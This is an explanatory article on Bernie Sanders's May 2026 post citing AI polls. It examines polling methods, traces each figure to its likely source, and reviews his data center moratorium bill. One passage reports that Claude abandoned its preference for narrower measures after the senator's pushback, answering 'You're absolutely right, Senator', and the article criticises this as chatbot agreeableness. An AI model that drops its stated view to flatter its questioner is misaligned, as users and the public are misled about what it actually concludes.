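# Bernie Sanders's May 2026 post citing polls to demand that Congress regulate AI

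## What Sanders posted, and how to read a poll

In May 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont, used opinion polls in a short post on X to argue for regulating artificial intelligence (AI). He wrote that 70% of Americans think AI is moving too fast, 77% think entire industries will be eliminated, and 97% want rules for AI safety. He ended by calling on Congress to regulate AI, writing, "Maybe, just maybe, it's time Congress listened to the American people" and "not just the billionaires pushing it."

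The fullest press account is *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*, from the cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto. It quotes the closing demand and the 77% line word for word but paraphrases the other two figures, so their wording is secondhand. The body of the article reports that 97% of people say AI safety should be regulated, but the headline broadens this to wanting AI regulated.

BeInCrypto doesn't say which day Sanders posted. Digital Today, a South Korean technology outlet, dates the BeInCrypto article to May 20 and says only that Sanders had posted "recently." According to BeInCrypto, he pointed to "Semafor and Gallup surveys." The news site Semafor ran a brief item with the same 70% figure on May 18. If Sanders took the number from there, he posted between May 18 and May 20.

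Semafor's item was a news brief, though, and its writers attributed the 70% to unnamed "polls." The most likely source is a poll that the polling company YouGov runs regularly with The Economist. In that poll, 71% of respondents said AI was moving too fast. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), published a day before Semafor's item, cites the same poll for its "over 70%" figure. The link between the poll and Sanders's post is an inference from the matching numbers.

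Sanders has run for president twice (The Independent) and is the ranking member, or leader of the minority side, of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). One senator can introduce a bill and publicize it, but passing it normally takes 60 of 100 senators to end debate, then a majority in the House of Representatives and the president's signature. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the AI bill that Sanders introduced that September "long odds." Sanders could not count on Democrats either. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that most lawmakers of both parties had rejected his proposed moratorium, or temporary legal halt, on building AI data centers.

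The post tried to persuade Sanders's colleagues by citing their voters' views, so its argument is only as strong as the polls behind it. Just below the senator's 70% figure, BeInCrypto mentions a recent Politico poll in which 44% of respondents said AI was developing too quickly. The 26-point gap on what sounds like the same question is far too wide to be chance in polls of ordinary size. Both polls could still have been done honestly, because results also depend on whom the pollsters asked and what answers they offered.

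### Who answers

A pollster questions a sample of people and uses their answers to estimate the views of the whole population. Most samples today come from a panel, a standing pool of people who have agreed to take surveys, and panels differ in how they recruit members.

Anyone can volunteer for an opt-in panel such as YouGov's, whose website invites readers to join and get paid for their opinions. The pollster then selects panel members who together resemble the population. For its poll of May 9–11, YouGov drew a random sample of people from a large Census Bureau survey, the 2019 American Community Survey, and used it as a guide for picking 1,549 adult citizens from its panel (YouGov, *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high*, 2026).

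Pollsters recruit a probability-based panel by picking phone numbers or home addresses at random and inviting whoever is there, so nearly every adult has a known chance of being asked and nobody can volunteer. Gallup (2025), describing a survey on AI from late 2024, says it recruits its panel by randomly dialing landlines and cellphones and by sampling addresses, and adds that it "is not an opt-in panel." Recruiting this way is slow and expensive, but it lets pollsters apply the statistics of random sampling more or less directly. An opt-in pollster has to assume that volunteers, once matched to the population on age, education and so on, think like everyone else.

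Neither kind of panel matches the country's population exactly, so pollsters correct the remaining differences by weighting. Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people and only 250 are men, although men make up half the population. The pollster counts each man as two people and each woman as two-thirds of a person, so that each group counts as 500 people.

YouGov does this on many traits at once. Its weights for the May poll covered gender, age, race, education, region, voter registration, party identification and past votes, with the 2024 presidential vote set at 48% for Kamala Harris and 50% for Donald Trump. Democrats are therefore unlikely to have been overrepresented in the weighted sample. A stronger objection concerns traits that have no official target. People who answer online surveys for money may be more at ease with technology than their neighbors of the same age and party, or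 more fed up with it, and the weights YouGov lists would not reveal either difference.

### What the margin of error covers

Even a perfectly random sample will miss the true figure by a little, because a different 1,549 people would have given slightly different answers. The margin of error describes the size of that miss. The textbook formula, for the usual 95% level of confidence, is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

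where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people interviewed. The margin is widest when p is one half, so pollsters usually publish that case. With n = 1,549 it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,549), or about 2.5 percentage points. In 95 of 100 samples drawn this way, the result would land within 2.5 points of the truth.

YouGov, however, gives a margin of about 3.5 points for this poll. Such a gap usually comes from weighting. In the example with 250 men, half of the final result rests on a quarter of the interviews, so a few unusual men can shift it. A standard approximation from the statistician Leslie Kish estimates the effective sample size by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,000,000 divided by about 1,333, or 750. The 1,000 interviews are therefore only as precise as 750 equally weighted ones, and the margin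 grows from 3.1 points to 3.6.

YouGov's 3.5-point margin of error implies an effective sample of about 780, half the number of people interviewed. For the 71% who said "too fast," the margin is a bit over 3 points, which puts the true figure between 68% and 74% if the panel is sound. Probability-based panels also have effective samples smaller than the number of people interviewed. Gallup interviewed 3,975 adults for its late-2024 survey, which would give a margin of 1.6 points by the textbook formula, but it published a margin of 2.6 points.

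Margins of error for subgroups are wider still. CBS News/YouGov (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults on May 13–15, which gives a textbook margin of about 2.2 points. On one question the weighted count of Black respondents was 254, for which the same formula gives about 6 points before accounting for weighting. Differences of a few points between parties or age groups therefore often reflect only sampling error.

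All of this concerns only error from chance. Gallup warns in its note on method that question wording and practical difficulties can also introduce error, and no formula can measure how much. Wording is probably a bigger problem than chance in polls about AI, because many people have no settled view on the subject.

### How the wording shapes the result

The simplest choice is whether to offer a "not sure" answer. YouGov (2026) reports that in the poll of May 9–11, 71% said AI was moving too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 2% said too slowly, which adds up to 100%. Three weeks later YouGov (2026) asked a similar question and got 65%, 22% and 1%. The missing 12% suggests that respondents this time had a "not sure" option, or something like it. Among those who chose one of the three answers, 74% said "too quickly", slightly more than before. The six-point drop may therefore only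 reflect undecided people being able to say so.

Multiple-answer questions can mislead in another way. If a pollster asks who should make rules for AI and lets people choose every institution they trust, the percentages can add up to far more than 100 because one person can be counted in several of them. The pollster can also count everyone who chose at least one answer, and that number is often very high. Such a count can differ widely from what people say about themselves. In Gallup's late-2024 survey, 99% of adults had used at least one of six common products that contain AI, but only 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week. A figure in the high nineties is a reason to check how the pollster calculated it.

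Concern questions measure how worried people are about a possible event, not whether they expect it. Someone can be very worried about a house fire but think one unlikely, or be sure that AI will wipe out travel agencies and not mind. In its May poll, YouGov asked how worried people were that AI would replace jobs that they or their families depend on. The answers split almost evenly: 25% were very worried, 26% somewhat, 25% slightly and 24% not at all. A headline writer could truthfully report that 25% of Americans are very worried, that 51% are at least somewhat worried, or that 76% are worried to some degree. On an expectation question from February, about two-thirds said that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country.

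Sanders wrote that 77% "think" entire industries will be eliminated. Digital Today paraphrased the same sentence as 77% who "worry" that AI could eliminate industries. These are different claims, and the only way to know which one the number supports is to read the pollster's question.

Poll respondents can easily agree that AI should be safe and subject to rules when the question doesn't mention anything they would have to give up. A trade-off question includes a downside. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a collection of survey results from a consumer advocacy group that favors regulation, includes one in which 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Among Republicans and independents, it was 79%. An advocacy group picks polls that suit it, but this result is still better evidence of support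 for regulation than a higher percentage on a question without a trade-off. It isn't evidence of support for any particular bill, because each respondent decided privately how strict the rules would be and how much they would slow development.

A senator up for reelection most wants to know an issue's salience, which is how much it matters to people compared with other issues. Pollsters usually measure this by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country or to rank a list. A question about AI alone cannot measure it, however lopsided the answer. In the Economist/YouGov poll that probably gave Sanders his 70%, 74% of respondents called partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of voting districts to favor one party, a major problem. That majority is slightly larger than the one on AI, but neither number shows how many people would switch their vote over the issue. Sanders's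 own account of how he might win depends on salience. In an interview for NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, he said that an AI bill of his could get through both chambers, starting at the grassroots. That requires voters to press their representatives about AI, which takes much more effort than agreeing with a pollster.

### The three figures and their likely sources

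The numbers and subject matter in Sanders's post match surveys by YouGov, Gallup, and Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, so the polls he cites are probably theirs. The Gallup survey is a later one than the late-2024 survey described above.

| Figure in the post | How the wording is known | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of Americans believe AI is moving too fast | Paraphrase by BeInCrypto | Economist/YouGov poll, May 9–11, 2026 |
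| "77% think entire industries will be eliminated" | Direct quotation in BeInCrypto | Blue Rose Research survey |
| 97% say AI safety should be regulated | Paraphrase by BeInCrypto | Gallup survey, 2025 |

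## The surveys behind the 97% and 77% figures, April 2025 to March 2026

The 97% in Sanders's post was a year old when he used it. It matches a survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that billionaire and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to keep the United States ahead in technology. Gallup questioned 3,128 adults online in April and May 2025 (Uchida, 2025, *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI*). It is slightly awkward for Sanders to rely on a survey from a billionaire's organization while urging Congress to listen to more than "just the billionaires". But the source also helps him, because SCSP had no obvious reason to inflate public support for regulation.

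*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Gallup's article on the results by Vigers and Lall, reports that 97% of Americans agree that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. With 3,128 respondents, the textbook margin of error for that figure is 0.6 points, and weighting would widen it only a little. What people were agreeing to matters more than sampling error, but the article is less clear about it.

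Opinion was more divided on who should write the rules. Just over half (54%) wanted the US government to make them for private companies developing AI, 53% wanted companies to work together on a shared set, and 16% would let each company make its own. Those figures add up to 123%, so people could evidently choose more than one answer.

### How Gallup may have reached 97%

The text of Vigers and Lall's article doesn't quote the question or explain how Gallup calculated the 97%. Gallup could have asked directly whether AI should be subject to rules. Or it could have counted everyone who chose at least one of the three kinds of rules, in which case nobody had to agree with a general statement.

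The count seems more likely. Elsewhere in the survey, 11% of respondents said they were unsure on a question about rules and speed, and 32% on whether the United States was keeping pace with other countries in AI. If Gallup had asked a direct question with an "unsure" option, more than 3% would probably have chosen it. Vigers and Lall also report the 97% alongside the disagreement over who should make the rules, which would be natural if both came from one question. This is still an inference, which could be checked against Gallup's questionnaire.

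If it is right, the 97% counted as supporting AI rules includes people who chose only "each company should create its own", which is close to the arrangement Sanders was objecting to.

If 97% of adults chose at least one kind of rule and 54% chose government rules, the remaining 43% chose only company-made rules. People who wanted each company to set its own rules make up at most 16 of those 43 points. So at least 27% of adults wanted companies to write shared rules and did not choose government rules.

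The 43% doesn't depend much on how Gallup calculated it. Even if Gallup asked a separate question about rules in general, at least 43% of adults agreed with rules but didn't choose government ones. In that case, some of them might have been unsure who should be responsible for the rules, or have picked an answer the article leaves out.

The figure in this survey closest to Sanders's demand that Congress regulate AI is 54%. It probably understates support for that demand, because people tend to tick fewer items on a list than they would approve if asked about each one separately, and not ticking "government" is not the same as opposing it. A Fox News poll also found a split between government and industry, though, with 51% of voters saying the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI and 54% saying the same of the tech industry.

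Support for company-made rules may be shallow. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, a plurality of 43% said industry-drafted regulations are meant mainly to serve the companies, and 9% said mainly the public. In 2025, Gallup's respondents were already wary of companies checking their own work. Asked who should test AI systems for safety before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the company that made the system.

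### What 97% agreement leaves open

The Gallup survey's best evidence of public support for regulation is the trade-off question in Public Citizen's memo. On that question, 80% chose to keep rules even if that slowed development, 9% chose speed even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% chose rules.

The 97% includes some adults who wanted less regulation or would accept it for the sake of speed. Only 3% of adults fall outside the 97%, yet 9% preferred speed even if it meant reducing rules, so at least 6% of adults belong to both groups. Uchida also mentions that 17% in the survey supported reducing regulation as a policy on AI. At least 14% of adults therefore wanted less regulation but still count toward the figure Sanders cited when asking for more.

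The answers to the trade-off question seem to reflect real opinions. Of the people who chose rules, 30% trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who chose speed. If most respondents had answered at random or picked whatever sounded responsible, the two groups' levels of trust would probably have been closer.

Even so, the question was ambiguous. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, but Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law to maintain. A respondent who thought the existing rules were fine could choose the same answer as one who wanted a new federal agency. Gallup also combined AI safety with data security, so someone worried mainly about stolen passwords had good reason to choose that answer too. Vigers and Lall acknowledge that the poll "did not explore which specific AI rules" people wanted to keep.

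Near-unanimous agreement about AI also predates the current political fight. *General attitudes toward AI* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) describes an experiment with 2,000 American adults, carried out years before ChatGPT. Zhang and Dafoe borrowed a statement from Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, that robots and AI "require careful management." They randomly assigned each respondent a version about AI, robots or both, so any clear difference between the groups would have come from the wording.

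Agreement hardly differed across the three versions. In *Appendix B* of the same report, 84% agreed with the statement about AI, 82% with the one about robots and 81.5% with the one about both. Zhang and Dafoe could not distinguish the gaps from zero. In the AI version, 4% disagreed and 11% answered "I don't know." Excluding the "I don't know" answers, 95% agreed, two points below Gallup's 97%.

The respondents weren't especially alarmed about AI. About 41% supported developing it and 22% were opposed, with most of the rest neutral. They also rated harm from AI in the next ten years among the less likely and less damaging of 15 global risks. More than half of AI's supporters must have agreed that it should be carefully managed, even if everyone who didn't agree was a supporter. But careful management might mean a competent engineering team to one person and a federal license for every new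 model to another.

Zhang and Dafoe varied only the technology, so the experiment can't show how much of the agreement came from the phrase "require careful management." They would have needed a version with the opposite claim, for instance that AI needs no special oversight. That version would have exposed acquiescence, the habit some people have of agreeing with almost any statement a pollster gives them.

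Both surveys rule out a large group of Americans who reject AI rules on principle, so a member of Congress who opposes every AI bill can't plausibly claim to speak for millions of voters who want no rules of any kind. The member can still say that voters would dislike a particular bill, and the 97% figure doesn't show otherwise.

Polls on whether the government should do more than it does now would have supported Sanders's demand better. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, reports that 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 13% thought it was. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, asked a similar question in February and March, and 65% answered "too little." These figures are well below 97%, but they measure how many people think current regulation falls short,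 which is much closer to what Sanders was telling Congress.

These majorities include Republicans, whose party controlled Congress. In Quinnipiac's poll, 59% of Republicans said the government wasn't doing enough, compared with 88% of Democrats. Five months after the post, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put support for more regulation at 66% overall and 61% among Republicans, with 12% of Americans wanting less.

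Support can also be very high when pollsters ask about specific rules. In its July survey, Verasight found that 89% of adults would require companies to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems. The same share wanted an independent review before such systems go into use, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one. Verasight asked these questions after Sanders's post, and they don't appear to have mentioned costs.

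Gallup and SCSP conducted another survey of 3,152 American adults in June 2026. The summary in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) covers AI use, trust, training and the economy but includes no result on safety rules, so it doesn't show whether the 97% figure has changed.

### Where the 77% comes from

The 77% figure very probably comes from Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a March 2026 slide deck. Both the number and the phrase about entire industries being eliminated match. The slides seem to have reached people in finance and economics before people in politics. Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* cites them under the file name "3.16.26 Odd Lots AI Presentation," and Odd Lots is a Bloomberg podcast.

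Blue Rose recruits respondents through online panels. The slides draw on two polls from that month, one of 2,716 people on March 10 and one of 6,594 people on March 11, and the 77% appears to come from the larger. Either sample would keep the textbook margin of error below two points. The pollsters asked how concerned people were about six possible events:

| Possible event | Concerned | Not concerned |
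|---|---|---|
| The government having no plan to protect workers from AI job losses | 79% | 16% |
| Young people finding fewer jobs because of AI | 79% | 17% |
| Entire industries being eliminated by AI faster than new ones can be created | 77% | 19% |
| AI pushing down wages for people like the respondent | 72% | 22% |
| The respondent or a family member losing a job to AI within a year | 56% | 38% |
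| The respondent or a family member losing a job within a year | 52% | 42% |

Sanders replaced the survey's word "concerned" with "think." People can worry about an event without expecting it, so the 77% figure doesn't measure how many expect industries to disappear. That share could be far lower or, in principle, higher.

The last two rows of the table show that concern doesn't always track likelihood. More people were concerned about losing a job to AI (56%) than about losing a job at all (52%), even though the first can't be more likely than the second. The four-point gap is small, but answers based on probability alone wouldn't differ in that direction. Naming a specific, much-discussed threat may make it easier to picture.

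Sanders also dropped the phrase "faster than new ones can be created." Industries disappear fairly often. Digital cameras destroyed most of the film-processing business and streaming finished off video-rental stores, and few people now think Congress should have prevented either. Someone who accepts such changes may still worry that AI will destroy old industries before new ones can employ their workers. Blue Rose asked about that worry, but Sanders turned it into a prediction of destruction, without mentioning what might replace the lost industries.

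The missing words also matter for policy, because a gap between old jobs and new ones is a reason to create jobs and support people in the meantime. Blue Rose's respondents leaned that way. Asked how the government should protect people from AI job losses, 54% chose making sure there were good new jobs, 17% chose direct income support, and 15% said the government should not intervene.

Blue Rose was careless with the wording before Sanders wrote his post. In its opening summary, it reported that 79% of the public worried that the government lacks a plan for the displacement of entire industries. The item about entire industries got 77%, and the 79% item was about protecting workers from job losses. Digital Today's version of Sanders's post, in which 77% "worry," is closer to the original question than the post was.

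### What people expect

Several pollsters have asked Americans what effects they expect AI to have, mostly on jobs. In an Economist poll in mid-February, YouGov (2026) found that 63% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States, 7% expected an increase and 12% expected no effect. A month later, Quinnipiac called randomly chosen phone numbers and found that 70% expected fewer job opportunities, 7% expected more and 18% expected little difference.

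Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026) covers almost exactly the days when Sanders was posting, May 13 to 18. Of the 1,000 adults asked whether they agreed that AI would cause widespread job losses for American workers within ten years, 68% agreed, 26% of them strongly, while 21% took no side and 11% disagreed. Respondents inclined to agree with any statement may have raised the 68% figure a little, but YouGov and Quinnipiac got similar results when they offered opposing answers instead of a single statement.

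Three pollsters that recruit respondents in different ways thus got figures between 63% and 70%. A survey by Gallup and Bentley University got a higher one. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly eight in ten respondents expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade. Sanders could have accurately written that about two-thirds of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, which most readers would have found nearly as alarming.

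None of these questions was about whether entire industries would vanish. The closest was in the 2025 Gallup survey that probably gave Sanders his 97%. Gallup asked whether AI would destroy more businesses than it created over the next ten years; 47% said it would, according to Uchida, and only 19% expected it to create more. Blue Rose's item also compared what AI destroys with what it creates, but Gallup asked for a prediction, and its result was 30 points lower than Blue Rose's.

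Some of those 30 points may reflect the passage of time. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. If expectations about businesses had risen by the same 14 points, they would have reached 61%. This is a rough guess, and a business is much smaller than an industry, but it suggests that a direct question about industries would have produced a number well below 77%.

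People are also more pessimistic about the country than about themselves. In the poll where 70% expected fewer job opportunities, only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all. Blue Rose's figures show the same pattern, with 79% on young people's prospects and 56% on the respondent's own family. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said people seem "more willing to predict a tougher market" than to see themselves losing out.

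This could make the issue affect votes less than the large poll numbers suggest, but political scientists have often found that voters respond to the national economy at least as much as to their own finances. A worker who feels secure in their own job can still vote against a government that seems to be letting other people's jobs disappear.

### A poll made for Democrats

Blue Rose works to elect Democrats. David Shor, a data analyst who advises the party, runs the firm. Its past clients include Future Forward, the largest outside spending group behind Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. The slides end with advice on persuasion. Between January 2025 and March 2026, Blue Rose tested more than 1,000 social media videos in surveys, measuring how much each raised support for Democrats, and concluded that populist messages about AI worked better than messages on other topics.

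One sample script warns that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, but gives no source for the figure. It then promises anyone replaced by AI a guaranteed new job, income protection up to $250,000, free healthcare and secure housing, all paid for by corporations and billionaires.

A firm with this purpose has reason to ask questions that make AI look threatening, and one of its trade-off questions is slanted that way. Respondents chose between helping workers who lose jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, and helping American companies outcompete the world, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US." They favored the first option by 58% to 20%, with 22% unsure. Gallup's trade-off question was more even-handed because it stated a clear downside for each option.

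The 77% figure is harder to dismiss as partisan. In the same month, the Quinnipiac University Poll, which is nonpartisan and doesn't rely on volunteers, found a similar level of concern, with 80% of adults very or somewhat concerned about AI. Blue Rose's slides also include results that don't suit the message. Asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 39% were pessimistic and 18% optimistic, but asked about the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. A pollster who wanted only negative results would have left out the second question. The difference between the two results is also a good reason not to treat any single number on AI as the public's settled view.

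Blue Rose also drew a different lesson from its research than Sanders did. It said too many conversations about AI dwell on policy specifics, timelines and regulation, which "is missing the point" for voters. It believes people see AI as part of a larger problem of high prices and an economy rigged for the wealthy, and want protection from both. Sanders has made that complaint for decades, so the poll suits his politics. But he placed the 77% beside a number about safety rules, which address a different problem. A law requiring safety tests for powerful AI systems might prevent a disaster without saving any jobs.

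Blue Rose ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters. This is the most discouraging figure for anyone hoping the post would move Congress, because most senators could ignore the 29th issue without fearing for their seats. According to the same slide, AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year, although an issue that starts near the bottom has more room to rise.

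The ranking may also understate how much AI matters politically. If voters do see AI as part of the cost of living and the job market, some who worry about it will have ranked "jobs" or "the economy" high and AI much lower. By October, Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to prioritize AI, though still behind inflation and the economy.

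## Sanders's push for AI law before the post, October 2025 to early May 2026

Sanders had been campaigning on AI for more than seven months when he posted his three poll figures in May 2026. For most of that time, he relied on predictions by technology executives, warnings from scientists and an estimate of job losses that his staff had made with ChatGPT, and he made little use of public opinion.

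### The 97 million jobs

In *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), the minority staff of the Senate HELP Committee estimated that AI and automation could replace 97 million US jobs within ten years. Sanders is the ranking member of the committee, which covers health and labor. Rinehart (2025), in *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, puts the workforce at 170 million, so the estimate would be 57% of it.

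The staff began with O*NET, a government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They took 15,638 tasks from 774 occupations and asked GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's models, how far AI and machines could automate each one in the next ten years. The possible ratings were not at all, partly, fully, and only with a human involved. The staff averaged the ratings for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones, and converted the average into a percentage of workers displaced. They then applied that percentage to the number of people in the occupation in 2023:

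jobs lost = share of workers displaced × workers in the occupation

For fast food and counter workers, the share came out at 89%, or 3.3 million lost jobs among about 3.7 million workers. The total for all occupations came to 97 million.

The employment counts are official statistics, but every percentage is based on a language model's guess about the future. The staff do not describe any test of those guesses, such as comparing them with what employers had already automated. They did acknowledge the "inherent limitations of ChatGPT" and called the result "one potential future."

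The step from tasks to workers is at least as shaky, and the staff don't explain how they made it. The newsletter *Faster, Please!* took them to have assumed that if AI could do 60 to 70% of a job's tasks, the same share of workers would lose their jobs, but admitted that this reading might be wrong. Suppose a firm has ten accountants and AI takes over 64% of their work, the report's figure for that occupation. If the workload stays the same and the firm can divide up the remaining tasks neatly, it needs about four accountants. But if cheaper accounting brings in more clients, it may keep most of the ten. A job can also survive because AI can't do one of its tasks, even one that takes up only a tenth of the worker's time, as Fast Company South Africa's *The US could lose 100 million jobs in the next 10 years* (2025) points out.

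The total also leaves out new jobs that AI might create. Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that the model does little to show whether employers would profit from replacing workers. These objections would hold even if GPT-4.1 had rated every task correctly.

Earlier forecasts of this kind give some reason for caution. *Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia* (2025), an attack on the report by the technology think tank ITIF, uses as its main example a well-known 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that put 47% of jobs at risk. According to ITIF, insurance underwriters were at the top of the study's list of at-risk jobs, yet their number grew by 16.4% between 2013 and the end of 2021. However, ITIF wrongly says that Sanders's staff relied on a government ranking of task complexity, when they used GPT-4.1's own ratings.

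Rinehart's comparison with normal job turnover is weaker. He notes that Americans lose 4 to 6 million jobs in a normal month, or 480 to 720 million in a decade, which makes 100 million look modest. But the staff were estimating how many positions would disappear, and when someone leaves a job, the employer usually hires a replacement.

Sanders also drew criticism from the left. The LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* faults him for repeating the AI industry's hype about what its products will soon do.

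Sanders soon dropped the caveats. His office's press release, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, attributed the percentages to a "ChatGPT-based model." A month later, Sanders wrote in a Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, that the report "found" AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs, and didn't mention ChatGPT. By February he was calling the report "well-researched" on the Senate floor. His May post similarly gave the 77% figure without its qualifications.

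### From a shorter workweek to a halt on data centers

At first, Sanders's proposals were about work. The October press release listed eight, none of which was a safety rule for AI. They included a 32-hour week with no loss in pay, a "robot tax" on companies that replace workers with machines, and seats for workers on corporate boards.

On December 16, Sanders called for a national moratorium on building data centers. Davidson (2025), in *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, says Sanders was probably the first member of Congress to do so. Companies train and run AI on computers in data centers, so a halt on construction would limit how fast the industry could grow.

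Twelve days later, Sanders was still tentative in an interview on CNN's *State of the Union* (2025). He said AI needed slowing down and that "one way to do it would probably be a moratorium." The host, Jake Tapper, asked whether the companies' wealth explained why Congress had done so little. Sanders pointed to their super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, and called this "one of the reasons." When Tapper asked whether a bipartisan majority would ever take significant action, Sanders said he didn't know.

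Sanders didn't yet present the public as ahead of Congress. On CNN he complained that the American people, like Congress and the media, had not had the discussion that AI required. At Stanford University in February 2026, Gambino reports in *‘Slow this thing down’*, he said that Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the speed and scale of what was coming. Ro Khanna, the Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in the House, appeared with him and shared many of his worries but not his remedy, preferring to let data centers grow with an emphasis on renewable energy and water efficiency.

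Meanwhile, local governments were making the idea seem less extreme. When Denver's mayor announced a data center moratorium on February 23, Sanders said people had seen his own proposal as "radical, fringe and Luddite" only a few months earlier (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*).

Two days later, in the Senate speech *Artificial Intelligence*, Sanders (2026) promised a bill to ban new AI data centers and "give democracy a chance to catch up." He repeated the jobs estimate but also cited better evidence from Stanford researchers, who had found a 16% relative decline in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. The study measured a decline that had already happened, but a decline in one group of workers is far smaller than a loss of 97 million jobs.

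On March 19 Sanders released a nine-minute video in which he questioned Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. According to IBTimes UK, he asked first about privacy and then about a moratorium. Claude at first favored narrower measures, such as requiring companies to get people's explicit consent before using their data. Sanders objected that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to block such safeguards. Claude's next answer began "You're absolutely right, Senator" and endorsed the moratorium.

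The video had over two million views within days. It was the second time in six months that Sanders had presented a chatbot's output as if it were testimony. The chatbot's reversal is worthless as evidence because, as Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026) points out, chatbots tend to agree with whoever is questioning them. A lobbyist who pushed in the other direction might well have got the opposite answer.

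The exchange shows that Sanders wanted a moratorium rather than narrower rules because he thought industry money would defeat ordinary safeguards. But a halt on construction would cost the companies far more than consent rules would, so they would have even more reason to spend money fighting it.

### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Sanders announced his bill with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, and introduced it on March 25. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would ban the construction of AI data centers, including those already being built, and upgrades to existing ones.

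The bill would count a site as an AI data center if it is used to develop or run AI models "at scale," a phrase the bill does not define. A site would also count if it has a capacity above 20 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes, and either can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or uses liquid cooling on its hardware. Those last two features are typical of the dense, hot-running machines used for AI, so a large but conventional data center could fall outside the definition. A site below 20 megawatts would still qualify if it runs AI models "at scale."

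The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that did all of the following:

- require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release
- make sure workers share in the economic gains from AI, with policies to prevent job displacement
- make sure new data centers don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and that they create union jobs
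- let affected communities approve or reject a data center
- expressly end the moratorium.

A strict safety law would therefore not be enough on its own to end the moratorium. The bill covers Sanders's October concerns about jobs as well as safety and the environment, and the package would be harder to pass than any one of its parts. In practice only the last condition would be binding, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium in a single sentence without meeting the others.

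The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers or other large-scale AI work to countries without comparable laws. The conditions are so demanding that the ban would probably cover most of the world. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the export ban as a way to stop a global race to build dangerous AI.

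The bill's main effect would be to give companies a strong reason to lobby for rules, because they couldn't build until Congress acted. Currently, they can keep building for as long as Congress does nothing. This is a better argument for a moratorium than anything in the Claude video, but companies would have that incentive only after the bill passed.

Sanders's data center moratorium bill was never likely to pass. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day he introduced it, and at the end of August LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) still listed no further action. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), no other senator had cosponsored it. Ocasio-Cortez didn't introduce the House version until June 24, a month after Sanders's post, with nine cosponsors (Office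 of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders’s New, Necessary, Bold Act*, based on an interview with him in the spring, gives the bill little chance and describes his immediate aim as starting a conversation.

### Polls enter the case

The bill opens with two pages of findings that quote Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Geoffrey Hinton and others on the power and dangers of AI. It contains no polling on what Americans think. On the day of the launch, Sanders told an interviewer he was amazed at how little Congress had done, given ordinary people's concerns (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but he gave no figures for those concerns.

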